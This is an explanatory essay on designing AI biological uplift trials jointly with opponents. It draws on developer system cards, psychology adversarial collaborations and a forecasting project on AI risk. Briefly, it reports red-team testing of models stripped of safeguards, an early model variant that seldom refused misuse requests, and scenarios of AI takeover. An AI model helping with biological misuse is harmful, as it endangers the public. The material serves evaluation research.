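# Adversarial collaboration between risk-skeptical and risk-concerned teams on AI uplift trials

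## Uplift trials, the two camps, and the idea of designing a study with an opponent

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves what people can do. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system, give both groups the same task and compare how well they do. "Uplift" is the improvement the system causes over a stated alternative, usually ordinary internet search. Researchers have run uplift trials in education, software development and political persuasion. In biology, the trials help assess whether a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon they could not have built otherwise.

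Experts disagree about how much AI raises the chance of biological misuse, and about which experiments could answer the question. Risk-concerned researchers expect a substantial increase, while risk-skeptical researchers expect a small one, for instance because they see hands-on laboratory skill as the main barrier. Each camp can find reasons to dismiss a trial designed by the other, so even an informative result may not narrow the dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, the two camps try to avoid this problem by designing one study together and agreeing, before anyone sees the data, what each possible result would mean.

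### How an uplift trial works

A small trial by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the basic form of an uplift trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

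The control arm is the group of participants who work without the AI system. Their results show how well people do the task without it. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a good plan came from the model, a search engine or what the participant already knew. A trial also needs an endpoint, the outcome by which it measures success, such as a grade or a finished laboratory task. The primary endpoint is the one outcome on which the organisers mainly judge the trial. They name it in advance because a trial records many outcomes, and a researcher who chooses among them afterwards can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

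Suppose each arm of a trial has 20 people, and 4 succeed with the internet alone while 6 succeed with the internet and AI. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase, but a difference this size could easily be luck with so few people.

Unlike an uplift trial, a benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to the model alone, with no human user and no laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22%, novices working with AI models reached 28%, and recent models answering by themselves reached 55 to 61%. Newer models may explain part of the gap between the last two scores, but it still suggests that people using a model can perform much worse than the model does alone, and a benchmark cannot detect that difference.

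Trials have weaknesses too. In a study led by the research organisation RAND, researchers interviewed 16 practitioners, according to an abstract published by Signature Science (2026), a firm that designs such tests. The practitioners said that AI systems change quickly, users' skill varies and keeps growing, and the baseline shifts. These problems make it hard to say what a finished trial implies about the next model.

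### What developers do with the evidence

AI developers use uplift evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They are two versions of one underlying model, and Fable 5 is the version with safeguards for general access.

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

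The system card describes two exercises as uplift trials. In the chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet, and Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group. But with only three people in the control group, a difference could arise by chance. For example, if the outcome were pass or fail and five of the ten chemists passed, all five would be in the model group one time in twelve even if the model made no difference. In the biology trial, five teams of three worked on a catastrophic scenario, and the card describes no control group.

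The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a third exercise, on a defensive problem in plant disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed every team with a specialist in the subject. All six teams had the model, so the exercise used expert graders' judgement in place of a control arm. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, compared with 16 hours with them.

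Based on this evidence and other test results, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and placed it near, but below, the CB-2 threshold. It released Fable 5 with new classifiers that automatically pass advanced biology requests to an older model, and began offering the full biological capabilities of Mythos 5 only to vetted users.

Anthropic acts without waiting for proof of uplift. When it first adopted its stricter protections, it called the step precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training. Under that rule, an inconclusive trial leaves the safeguards in place. A risk-skeptical biologist may object that the safeguards hinder legitimate research, which is one reason the two camps care how a trial defines an inconclusive result.

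Other release decisions rely on benchmarks. In October 2026 OpenAI released a biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, to approved organisations and classified its biological risk as "High". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds for that level on three of four evaluations, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The biology evaluations listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) test the model and do not compare people who have it with people who lack it. One point in dispute is whether such scores are good evidence of what people could do with the model.

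### What the two camps dispute

The best-known disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes the skeptical case in *Tacit Knowledge*. Olvera writes that published protocols have existed for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out, which biologists learn through years of mentorship and failure. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory started from a similar premise, writing in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill, more often than knowledge, is the primary barrier for an untrained person.

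Olvera also argues, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, that help with a few steps changes little because a weapon requires many steps in sequence. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of finishing. Raising one of them to 90% increases the overall chance to only about 1.4%, but raising all seven to 70% increases it to about 8%, ten times the original figure. The calculation also assumes one attempt at each step, and a patient attacker may get several. The argument therefore depends on how many steps the help covers, which a trial can measure.

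The risk-concerned camp replies that bad advice, as well as poor lab skills, may have held novices back. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts of one laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If that explains much of the failure, more accurate models would remove part of the barrier even if novices' lab skills didn't improve.

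The camps also disagree about how far benchmark scores carry over to the laboratory. Skeptics can point to the same trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which found no significant difference on the primary endpoint between novices with AI and novices with only the internet. The concerned camp answers that developers have since released stronger models, and that novices with a few weeks' practice may not show what a determined user could get from a model.

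Some of the concerned camp's most vivid evidence comes from experts who test the models themselves. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who found one chatbot's unprompted advice "chilling". Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, described detailed answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. The companies responded that such answers reflect public information. Settling this dispute requires a control arm of people without the model, because even an alarming transcript doesn't show how much the model adds.

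Another disagreement is over who poses the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears people who are malicious but otherwise average. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he warns that if many such people gain an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first thing to explain about terrorism is why there is so little of it.

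Others think the focus on novices is itself misleading. The forum essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that past attackers often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had graduate chemists and biologists among its members. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). People who hold this view find little reassurance in a trial that shows no uplift among undergraduates, because they think the participants are the wrong people to test.

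Many researchers don't fit neatly into either camp. Luca Righetti co-authored the novice trial and wrote about it in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He wrote that the trial's result put current risk lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but he also warned that trials may underestimate real-world capability and urged companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need. Anthropic takes precautions, but it gives less weight to impressive test results because, in its experience, performance in real use tends to lag behind them. The labels "skeptical" and "concerned" mark the ends of a range, and a person may be at different points on it for different questions.

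### Adversarial collaboration and friendly replication

An adversarial collaboration is a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. They agree beforehand on what each side predicts and what each result would mean. Often a neutral person or group, called an arbiter, moderates the negotiation, holds the data or runs the study. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe the method as a way to resolve scientific conflicts. They explain that even a well-intentioned team may choose poor measures of the important quantities if it lacks competing perspectives. They add that some disputes are illusory because the parties use one word for different things. Uplift research looks vulnerable to such misunderstandings. Gupta (2026), who proposes a common framework for uplift studies, notes that existing ones differ in whom they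 count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with and how they turn scores into decisions.

A friendly replication is a repeat of a study by the original team, or by one that shares its assumptions and expectations. It can show that the first result was a fluke, or that someone made a mistake in running the experiment or analysing the data. It is easier on the people involved because nobody has to negotiate with an opponent. But a sympathetic team may overlook flaws in the original design. If the first trial taught participants too little about getting good answers from the model, a faithful repeat will have the same flaw, and matching results will look like confirmation.

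### Why secrecy makes the choice of checker matter

In most of science, researchers publish their methods, and anyone can check them for errors. Researchers who study biological threats deliberately publish less, because a full account of a test might help an attacker. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds the methods and results of many such evaluations very opaque, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what they measure. Concern about dangerous information may be part of the reason, though Epoch doubts it is the only one.

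*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to draw new threat ideas out of a model without safeguards. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict, that the model was weak at this, but the details stayed within the testing group. Publishing more might well have been wrong. Still, readers can't check whether the experts pushed hard enough, which will concern those worried about risk, or whether the exercise was relevant, which skeptics will question.

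Anthropic disclosed that unnoticed tool errors had slightly affected its biology tests of an earlier model. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected a published score for its GPT-6 Astra model from 61.6% to 59.2%, because that model had used web search during SecureBio's test and the models in the comparison had not. Neither error was large, but the second kind matters to the dispute because unequal conditions made one model look better than its rivals.

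An outsider with confidential access can find more. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests in one misuse test when its external filters were switched off. The testers told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

Whether a reviewer shares the researchers' assumptions matters much more when only two or three teams can see a study's details than when hundreds of strangers can. A reviewer from the opposite camp has a motive to question choices that a sympathetic one would pass over, such as too weak a control arm or too easy a task. A developer can give an opponent confidential access without making the details public.

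### How far anyone has taken the idea

Searches up to December 2026 found no completed biological uplift trial that risk-skeptical and risk-concerned researchers designed together. Developers and governments do not publish every trial they run, so an unpublished one may exist.

Isch and colleagues list 17 published adversarial collaborations, most of them in psychology and behavioural economics. Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* describes a project at the University of Pennsylvania, run by Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, that helps rival scientists design joint research. Skeptical and concerned forecasters have also worked together on AI risk in general, but they did not run a laboratory experiment.

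In biology, parts of the procedure already exist separately. The organisers of the novice trial registered its primary endpoint in advance, and experts and forecasters predicted the outcome. Righetti writes that the trial also supplied a baseline for what novices can do unaided, which had been a major point of disagreement. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such a body might be able to host a joint trial, but the lab's announced purposes are to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. They do not include having the two camps design a study together.

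## How adversarial collaboration works and what it has achieved in psychology and neuroscience

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out the best-known rules for adversarial collaboration after running three experiments together. They believed the method was new, but four months later they published an *Erratum* apologising to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had worked through a dispute about goal setting in much the same way in 1988.

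Adversarial collaborations can succeed in three ways. The opponents may design a better study than either would have alone, they may agree on what the study found, or someone may change their mind. Better studies are common, at least according to the people who ran them. Opponents also agree fairly often on what the study found, but they often still disagree about what the findings mean, and they rarely change their minds.

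### The procedure, step by step

The 2001 dispute began with a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and, as a student, cared about discrimination and social justice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people judge "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect.

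Kahneman and Tversky thought people rate Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because they judge by resemblance, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one. Ralph Hertwig had another explanation for the answers in studies that ask how many women in a group fit each description. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean both groups added together, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. On that reading, it is correct to give a larger number for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

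An adversarial collaboration usually starts with each side restating the other's view. In the version that Clark and Tetlock's project at the University of Pennsylvania promotes, each side must accept the other's description of its view as fair. This step brings out misunderstandings and concessions. For example, Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous but did not believe his participants had read it Hertwig's way, which left a narrower question that an experiment could answer.

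The opponents then look for an experiment whose result they predict differently. Hertwig and Kahneman both expected the mistake to vanish with the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists", so testing that phrase could not favor either side. Hertwig expected "bank tellers and are feminists", an awkward wording that can hardly mean two groups added together, to remove the mistake as well, while Kahneman expected the mistake to persist.

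Mellers and colleagues advise asking a trusted colleague to act as arbiter if the theories are far apart or the two laboratories work very differently. Barbara Mellers was herself an arbiter in 2001. Much of the job is diplomacy. In Isch and colleagues' review of 13 projects, arbiters reported pausing heated meetings, moving the two sides into separate email threads and reminding busy people about deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that her sympathies couldn't affect her work.

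The sides then agree on the design and analysis, and many now preregister them by filing the plan before collecting data. Each side has to accept the study as a fair test before it knows whom the result will favour. One participant in the review contrasted this with the usual pattern, where researchers argue afterwards about data that only one side collected.

In 2001, Mellers gave separate groups of students a description of Linda and asked how many of 100 people like her would fit one label. In two of the three experiments the students also judged unrelated "filler" labels, such as high school teachers. The average estimates were:

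| Label | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The mistake occurred wherever participants gave a combined label a significantly higher estimate than "bank tellers" alone. Experiment 1 favoured Kahneman, since Hertwig's unambiguous wording made no difference. Both men had expected the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists" not to produce the mistake, but it did.

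Hertwig suspected that the filler label had affected the result and asked for a second experiment without one. This time his wording removed the mistake, as he had originally predicted. Kahneman thought that people reason more carefully when they judge a single label, so he asked for a third experiment with five fillers, and the mistake returned. Each man's follow-up supported his own view, and nobody had predicted the overall pattern.

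The last step is a joint paper. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman together wrote the account of the dispute and the results. Hertwig and Kahneman then each wrote a discussion giving his own interpretation.

### Rules against explaining a result away

Researchers who dislike a result can usually find a reason to dismiss it, such as unclear instructions or the wrong participants. Such objections are hard to forbid because they are sometimes valid, but several of the eight suggestions from Mellers and colleagues are meant to limit them.

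Before the study, each side should identify results that would change its mind, "at least to some extent", and say how it would interpret results that go against its expectations. The arbiter writes these statements down so that the sides don't later disagree about what they said. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, their first study should include a replication that both accept.

The sides should also expect the first study to be inconclusive. Each may propose one further experiment, so a losing side that later thinks of an objection has to turn it into a prediction and test it. Hertwig and Kahneman both did this. The limit of one is just as important, because without it a disappointed side could keep asking for experiments until one favored its view.

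The arbiter controls the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone and must report how that happened, so neither side can suppress a result by withdrawing. The arbiter also enforces agreed limits on the length of the separate discussions, but authors can use a footnote to tell readers where to find further comments.

The remaining advice is about keeping the project going. The participants should work to deadlines, since delay is "likely to breed discord". The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish. Journal editors should also know that demands for major revisions could be impossible to meet, because every change would reopen the negotiation.

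These rules ask each side to name results that would change its mind, but not by how much, so a person who promised to move "to some extent" can claim to have kept the promise after hardly moving. The 2001 study has a related weakness, because its explanation of Experiment 2 was one that Kahneman himself called post hoc. He partly made up for this by listing experiments that could refute it. For example, if the account is right, the mistake should return when people have to hold something else in mind while they answer.

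### Better studies

*It Was Science at Its Best*, an article from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, describes a dispute over goal setting. Latham had found that letting people help set their goals did little for their commitment or performance, while Erez had found that it helped. With Locke as mediator, they went through each other's studies and together listed differences that might explain the conflicting results.

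They came up with five differences between their experiments. Latham's tasks may have seemed more important to participants. Erez had used group discussions, while Latham had paired each participant with a supervisor or experimenter. Half of Erez's participants had set their own goals before receiving new ones. Erez worked in Israel and Latham mostly in North America. Their instructions also differed, in ways their published papers did not fully describe. Latham's experimenters thanked people and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's told them what score to reach and how long they had.

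Latham and Erez planned two experiments, with two more in reserve, and ran all four. They agreed that an assigned goal works as well as a jointly set one if the experimenter explains and "sells" it, but that a curt order works less well. Most of the other differences between their procedures had little effect, or changed people's commitment to the goal but not their performance. The paper also disclosed mistakes the experimenters had made. Locke was struck by how many procedures differed between two people supposedly studying the same thing. In a friendly replication, either side could easily have repeated its own procedures without noticing how they differed from the other's.

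Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, asked whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are the rigid ones. The team included researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier studies. Each adversary rated every measure separately, noting among other things whether it was mixed up with ideology, and then they met to compare ratings. The only measure they all accepted was how far people revise a belief when they see evidence.

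Before choosing its materials, the team tested 26 pairs of opposed political statements and 46 sources of information on about 2,000 people. It kept statements that matched each other in their appeal to left and right, and sources that both sides trusted about equally. A moderator carried out all the analyses. The moderator had no part in the design and had not published first-authored work supporting any of the three views.

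Because the team required unanimity, it rejected 43 measures and could draw no conclusions about them. The paper limits its conclusions to belief revision, and a defender of a rejected measure can fairly reply that nobody has tested it. Uplift research would face the same trade-off, since a task that both camps accept may cover only a small part of what they disagree about.

Participants generally think the extra work is worthwhile. Most of the 29 researchers who responded to Isch and colleagues rated their adversarial collaboration as better than their other published work, and none rated it worse. The arbiters, who could see what each team would have done without an opponent, reported that the teams could have made very different choices and reached confident, contradictory results. However, they were all judging their own projects, and the review did not measure quality independently.

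Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, closely replicated the 2001 study of the Linda problem with 1,032 participants in four groups. The original groups had averaged 108 people in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 40 in the third. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, records the outcome as mixed. The mistake appeared again for Linda but not for James, a second character in the 2001 experiments, and the replication found no support for Hertwig's idea about ambiguous wording.

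A design that both opponents accepted still left part of the result in doubt. The three 2001 experiments differed in how they were run as well as in their filler labels. The first used a take-home questionnaire, the second paid students a dollar, and the third took place in a classroom at another university. Hertwig and Kahneman each had a motive to look for flaws that would hurt his own side, but neither had a special reason to worry about small groups or changing samples, which threatened both sides alike.

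### Agreement on the facts, argument over their meaning

Bowes and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 6,181 participants. People rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. More politically extreme participants also tended to move slightly less, by 1.0 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity in the combined data.

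The whole team accepted the size and direction of these effects but disagreed about which theory they support. Someone who thinks conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference went the same way in both studies, on a test built to be fair to everyone. Someone who thinks the two sides are alike can reply that a gap of two or three points on such a long scale is close to nothing. Bowes and colleagues describe both readings as understandable.

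The team deliberately did not set a smallest effect that would count as meaningful, because it considered any cut-off arbitrary and found no suitable benchmark in earlier research. Those are real difficulties, but the decision predictably let each camp interpret the same small result in its own way. Two camps that dispute whether AI help is large or small would have the same problem if they agreed to measure uplift without saying how much of it would matter.

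The paper's abstract also includes a potentially misleading figure, even though rivals wrote the paper together. The figure is the gap between liberals and conservatives as a share of the typical spread between individuals. It is 0.11 in the first study and 0.10 in the second, but only about 0.05 in the abstract, which covers both. Pooling the samples probably explains the drop. Both groups moved more in the first study, which had a larger share of conservatives, so pooling raises the conservative average relative to the liberal average. Calculated from the published group averages, the pooled gap is about 0.9 points, smaller than the gap in either study. All of these differences are tiny, and the main conclusion stands.

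In the largest test so far, the Cogitate Consortium compared two neuroscientific theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a major part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system are bound together, and its supporters locate it mainly towards the back of the brain. According to idw's press release on the project, *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics led the consortium, which favoured neither theory.

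*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome of an adversarial collaboration between proponents of the two theories. Its co-authors include leading proponents of both, among them Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for integrated information. The proponents and the neutral researchers preregistered the design, the conflicting predictions and the interpretation of each outcome. Ferrante and colleagues showed clearly visible images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods. According to its project page, the consortium presented the full results of the first experiment to the adversaries at a meeting in Paris.

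The timing of brain activity was central to the test. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The consortium found activity at the back that lasted as long as the image did, but no sustained synchronisation. It found information about the image at the front, but generally no burst when the image vanished. Each theory therefore made some correct predictions but failed on one that its supporters had accepted beforehand.

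The argument over what this meant started before the paper came out. The consortium announced its first results in 2023, and some press coverage presented integrated information theory as ahead. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls this period a particularly low point in an already bitter debate. The signatories objected to the predictions being tested, not to how well the experiments were done. They argued that the predictions came from particular theorists and had little logical connection to the theory's core, so confirming them would do little to support it.

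The objection identifies a weakness in the method, because the proponents' agreement on which predictions mattered did not bind anyone else. The researchers who signed the letter had no part in choosing the predictions and did not accept that the test was about the theory at all. An uplift trial could meet the same response if two small groups of researchers agreed on what its results would mean and the rest of each camp learned of the agreement only when the results came out.

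### Changed minds

Isch and colleagues asked their 29 participants whether they or their opponents had changed their views. About a third described some change, about a quarter described none, and roughly four in ten gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results fitted the opponent's theory better than their own. Five people complained that their opponent had not changed position enough. The reviewers knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat.

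When people did change their views, they usually gave up part of a claim. In 2001 Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, while Kahneman accepted that some conditions stop people from judging by resemblance. They still disagreed about the underlying theory. Other participants in the review said they learned where their own idea holds and where their opponent's does.

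This pattern may be a reasonable response to the results. One arbiter with experience of several projects said that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the results had not called for it because both sides had tended to exaggerate beforehand. If the truth lies between two positions, each side should move only a little. Another possible explanation is that people defend their views even in a well-run project. Nobody who answered the survey thought the other side had come out ahead, which makes the first explanation hard to accept in full, although people whose theories did well may also have been more willing to answer.

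The review can't settle the matter, because the reviewers asked participants to recall their earlier views after the work was over. They recommend questioning participants both before and after. Otherwise, someone whose confidence fell from 90% to 70% may sincerely report no change because they never wrote down the first number.

The consciousness project did produce one public concession. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes how Koch conceded a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers. In 1998 Koch had wagered that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. The deadline made the bet easy to judge, which helps explain why he could concede it without dispute. The bet also committed him to less than a theory would, so he could admit that the discovery had not arrived on time and still support integrated information theory.

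### Who takes part, and under what conditions

People who have finished such a project give fairly consistent advice. Participants in the review recommended choosing opponents who respect the other side's work and are curious about why they might be wrong. They also wanted an arbiter both sides trust, a written agreement so detailed that one of them compared it to a contract, and junior researchers on the team, who have less invested in the old theories. SIOP draws similar conditions from the 1988 case and adds that the opponents must not dislike each other personally.

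Isch and colleagues also think the method needs a real, well-defined disagreement, so they don't recommend it for every dispute. They suggest combining it with registered reports, in which a journal accepts a paper based on its methods before anyone has collected data. Early acceptance protects the collaborators from being rejected over their results, because opponents who restrain each other will more often produce small, qualified findings, and journals tend to reward large, surprising ones.

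In a 2009 paper on unconscious bias, Tetlock and Mitchell argued that adversarial collaboration is easiest when the theories are testable, both camps accept the same standards of evidence, and the disagreement is respectful, which is also when people need it least. They said it is hardest when researchers cannot agree on what would prove a view wrong, must rely on second-best methods, attack each other personally, and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness.

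The uplift dispute has features of both situations. Many of the researchers hold intermediate views, and some already work together. But nobody can ethically run the experiment that would answer the question directly, so every trial uses a harmless substitute whose relevance is open to challenge. The results also affect companies' products and governments' rules, so people outside the research have a stake in what each side concedes.

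A common objection is that if only reasonable people agree to take part, a project may bring together the moderates of each camp and leave the main dispute unresolved. The review offers some support for this. All of its participants had finished or nearly finished their projects, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. The reviewers also suspect that researchers who doubt their theory would survive a test are the most likely to stay away. The standard advice to pick agreeable opponents adds to this selection effect.

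The main cases only partly fit the objection. Kahneman was defending one of his own best-known findings, and the consciousness project recruited the leading proponents of both theories. These people may have been moderate in temperament, but they held strong opinions. Such people may be rare in any field, but a project that recruits them has a better chance of persuading the rest of their camp.

When a theory's leading proponents refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who have worked with them but are less identified with the theory. This brings the camp's arguments into the design, but the absent leaders have not committed to the result and can still say their side was badly represented.

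## What happened when skeptical and concerned forecasters worked together on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk between 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought the chance was substantial. They spent eight weeks debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The skeptics' median forecast of the chance of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

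The project ran no experiment, so it mainly shows what discussion can do without new data. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

The same institute had run a larger tournament in 2022, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that this was because the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or because the experts had argued the concerned view poorly. The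 2023 project was a chance to try again with fewer people, more hours and stronger advocates.

### Who took part

The institute chose the skeptics from participants in its own tournament who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, explained their reasoning well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It wanted people who would probably forecast above 10% and could discuss their views constructively.

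The funder's staff were well placed to help choose the concerned side, though their involvement may look suspicious. They were likely to know who could argue that case well, and one complaint about the tournament had been that its advocates were weak. The preference for cooperative people also makes the result more informative, since less cooperative opponents would probably have converged even less.

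Skeptics spent more time on the project than concerned participants did, with a median of 80 hours compared with 31. Skeptics also received extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether the concerned camp's arguments could persuade skeptics than of whether skeptics' arguments could persuade the concerned camp.

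Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when forum exchanges turned hostile.

### How far the forecasts moved

The participants were forecasting the risk of "existential catastrophe", which meant human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

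| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not really move as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast just to correct a typing error. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and nobody in that group raised one.

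The change slightly favored the skeptics, but three of the six gave reasons for it that had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think an AI takeover without extinction was more likely, and one gave no reason. The project had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating anyone, so its results can't show how much the discussion contributed.

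In the 2023 project, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than fixing a typing error, but the gap between the camps barely closed. Isch and colleagues surveyed people afterwards about whether anyone had changed their mind. A survey like that might have made the 2023 project look quite persuasive, because it would not have measured whether the camps moved closer together.

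The participants seemed to know each other's arguments. In a final survey, both groups listed the strongest arguments for each side, and the lists were similar. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, though they allow that deeper understanding might take longer.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned case left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because someone can repeat an opponent's arguments accurately without seeing the problem from the opponent's starting point. Skeptics tended to treat survival as the normal outcome and ask how many things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants often started from the opposite assumption.

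### Measuring how much a question matters

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The institute then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was no, as implied by each person's forecasts.

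It used these numbers to calculate two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects a question's answer to inform their forecast of the outcome they ultimately care about, here whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It is high when the answer is uncertain and would change the person's forecast a lot. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

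Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the value of information with a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower the forecast to 6.2% if it did. If it didn't, the forecast would have to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to the original figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

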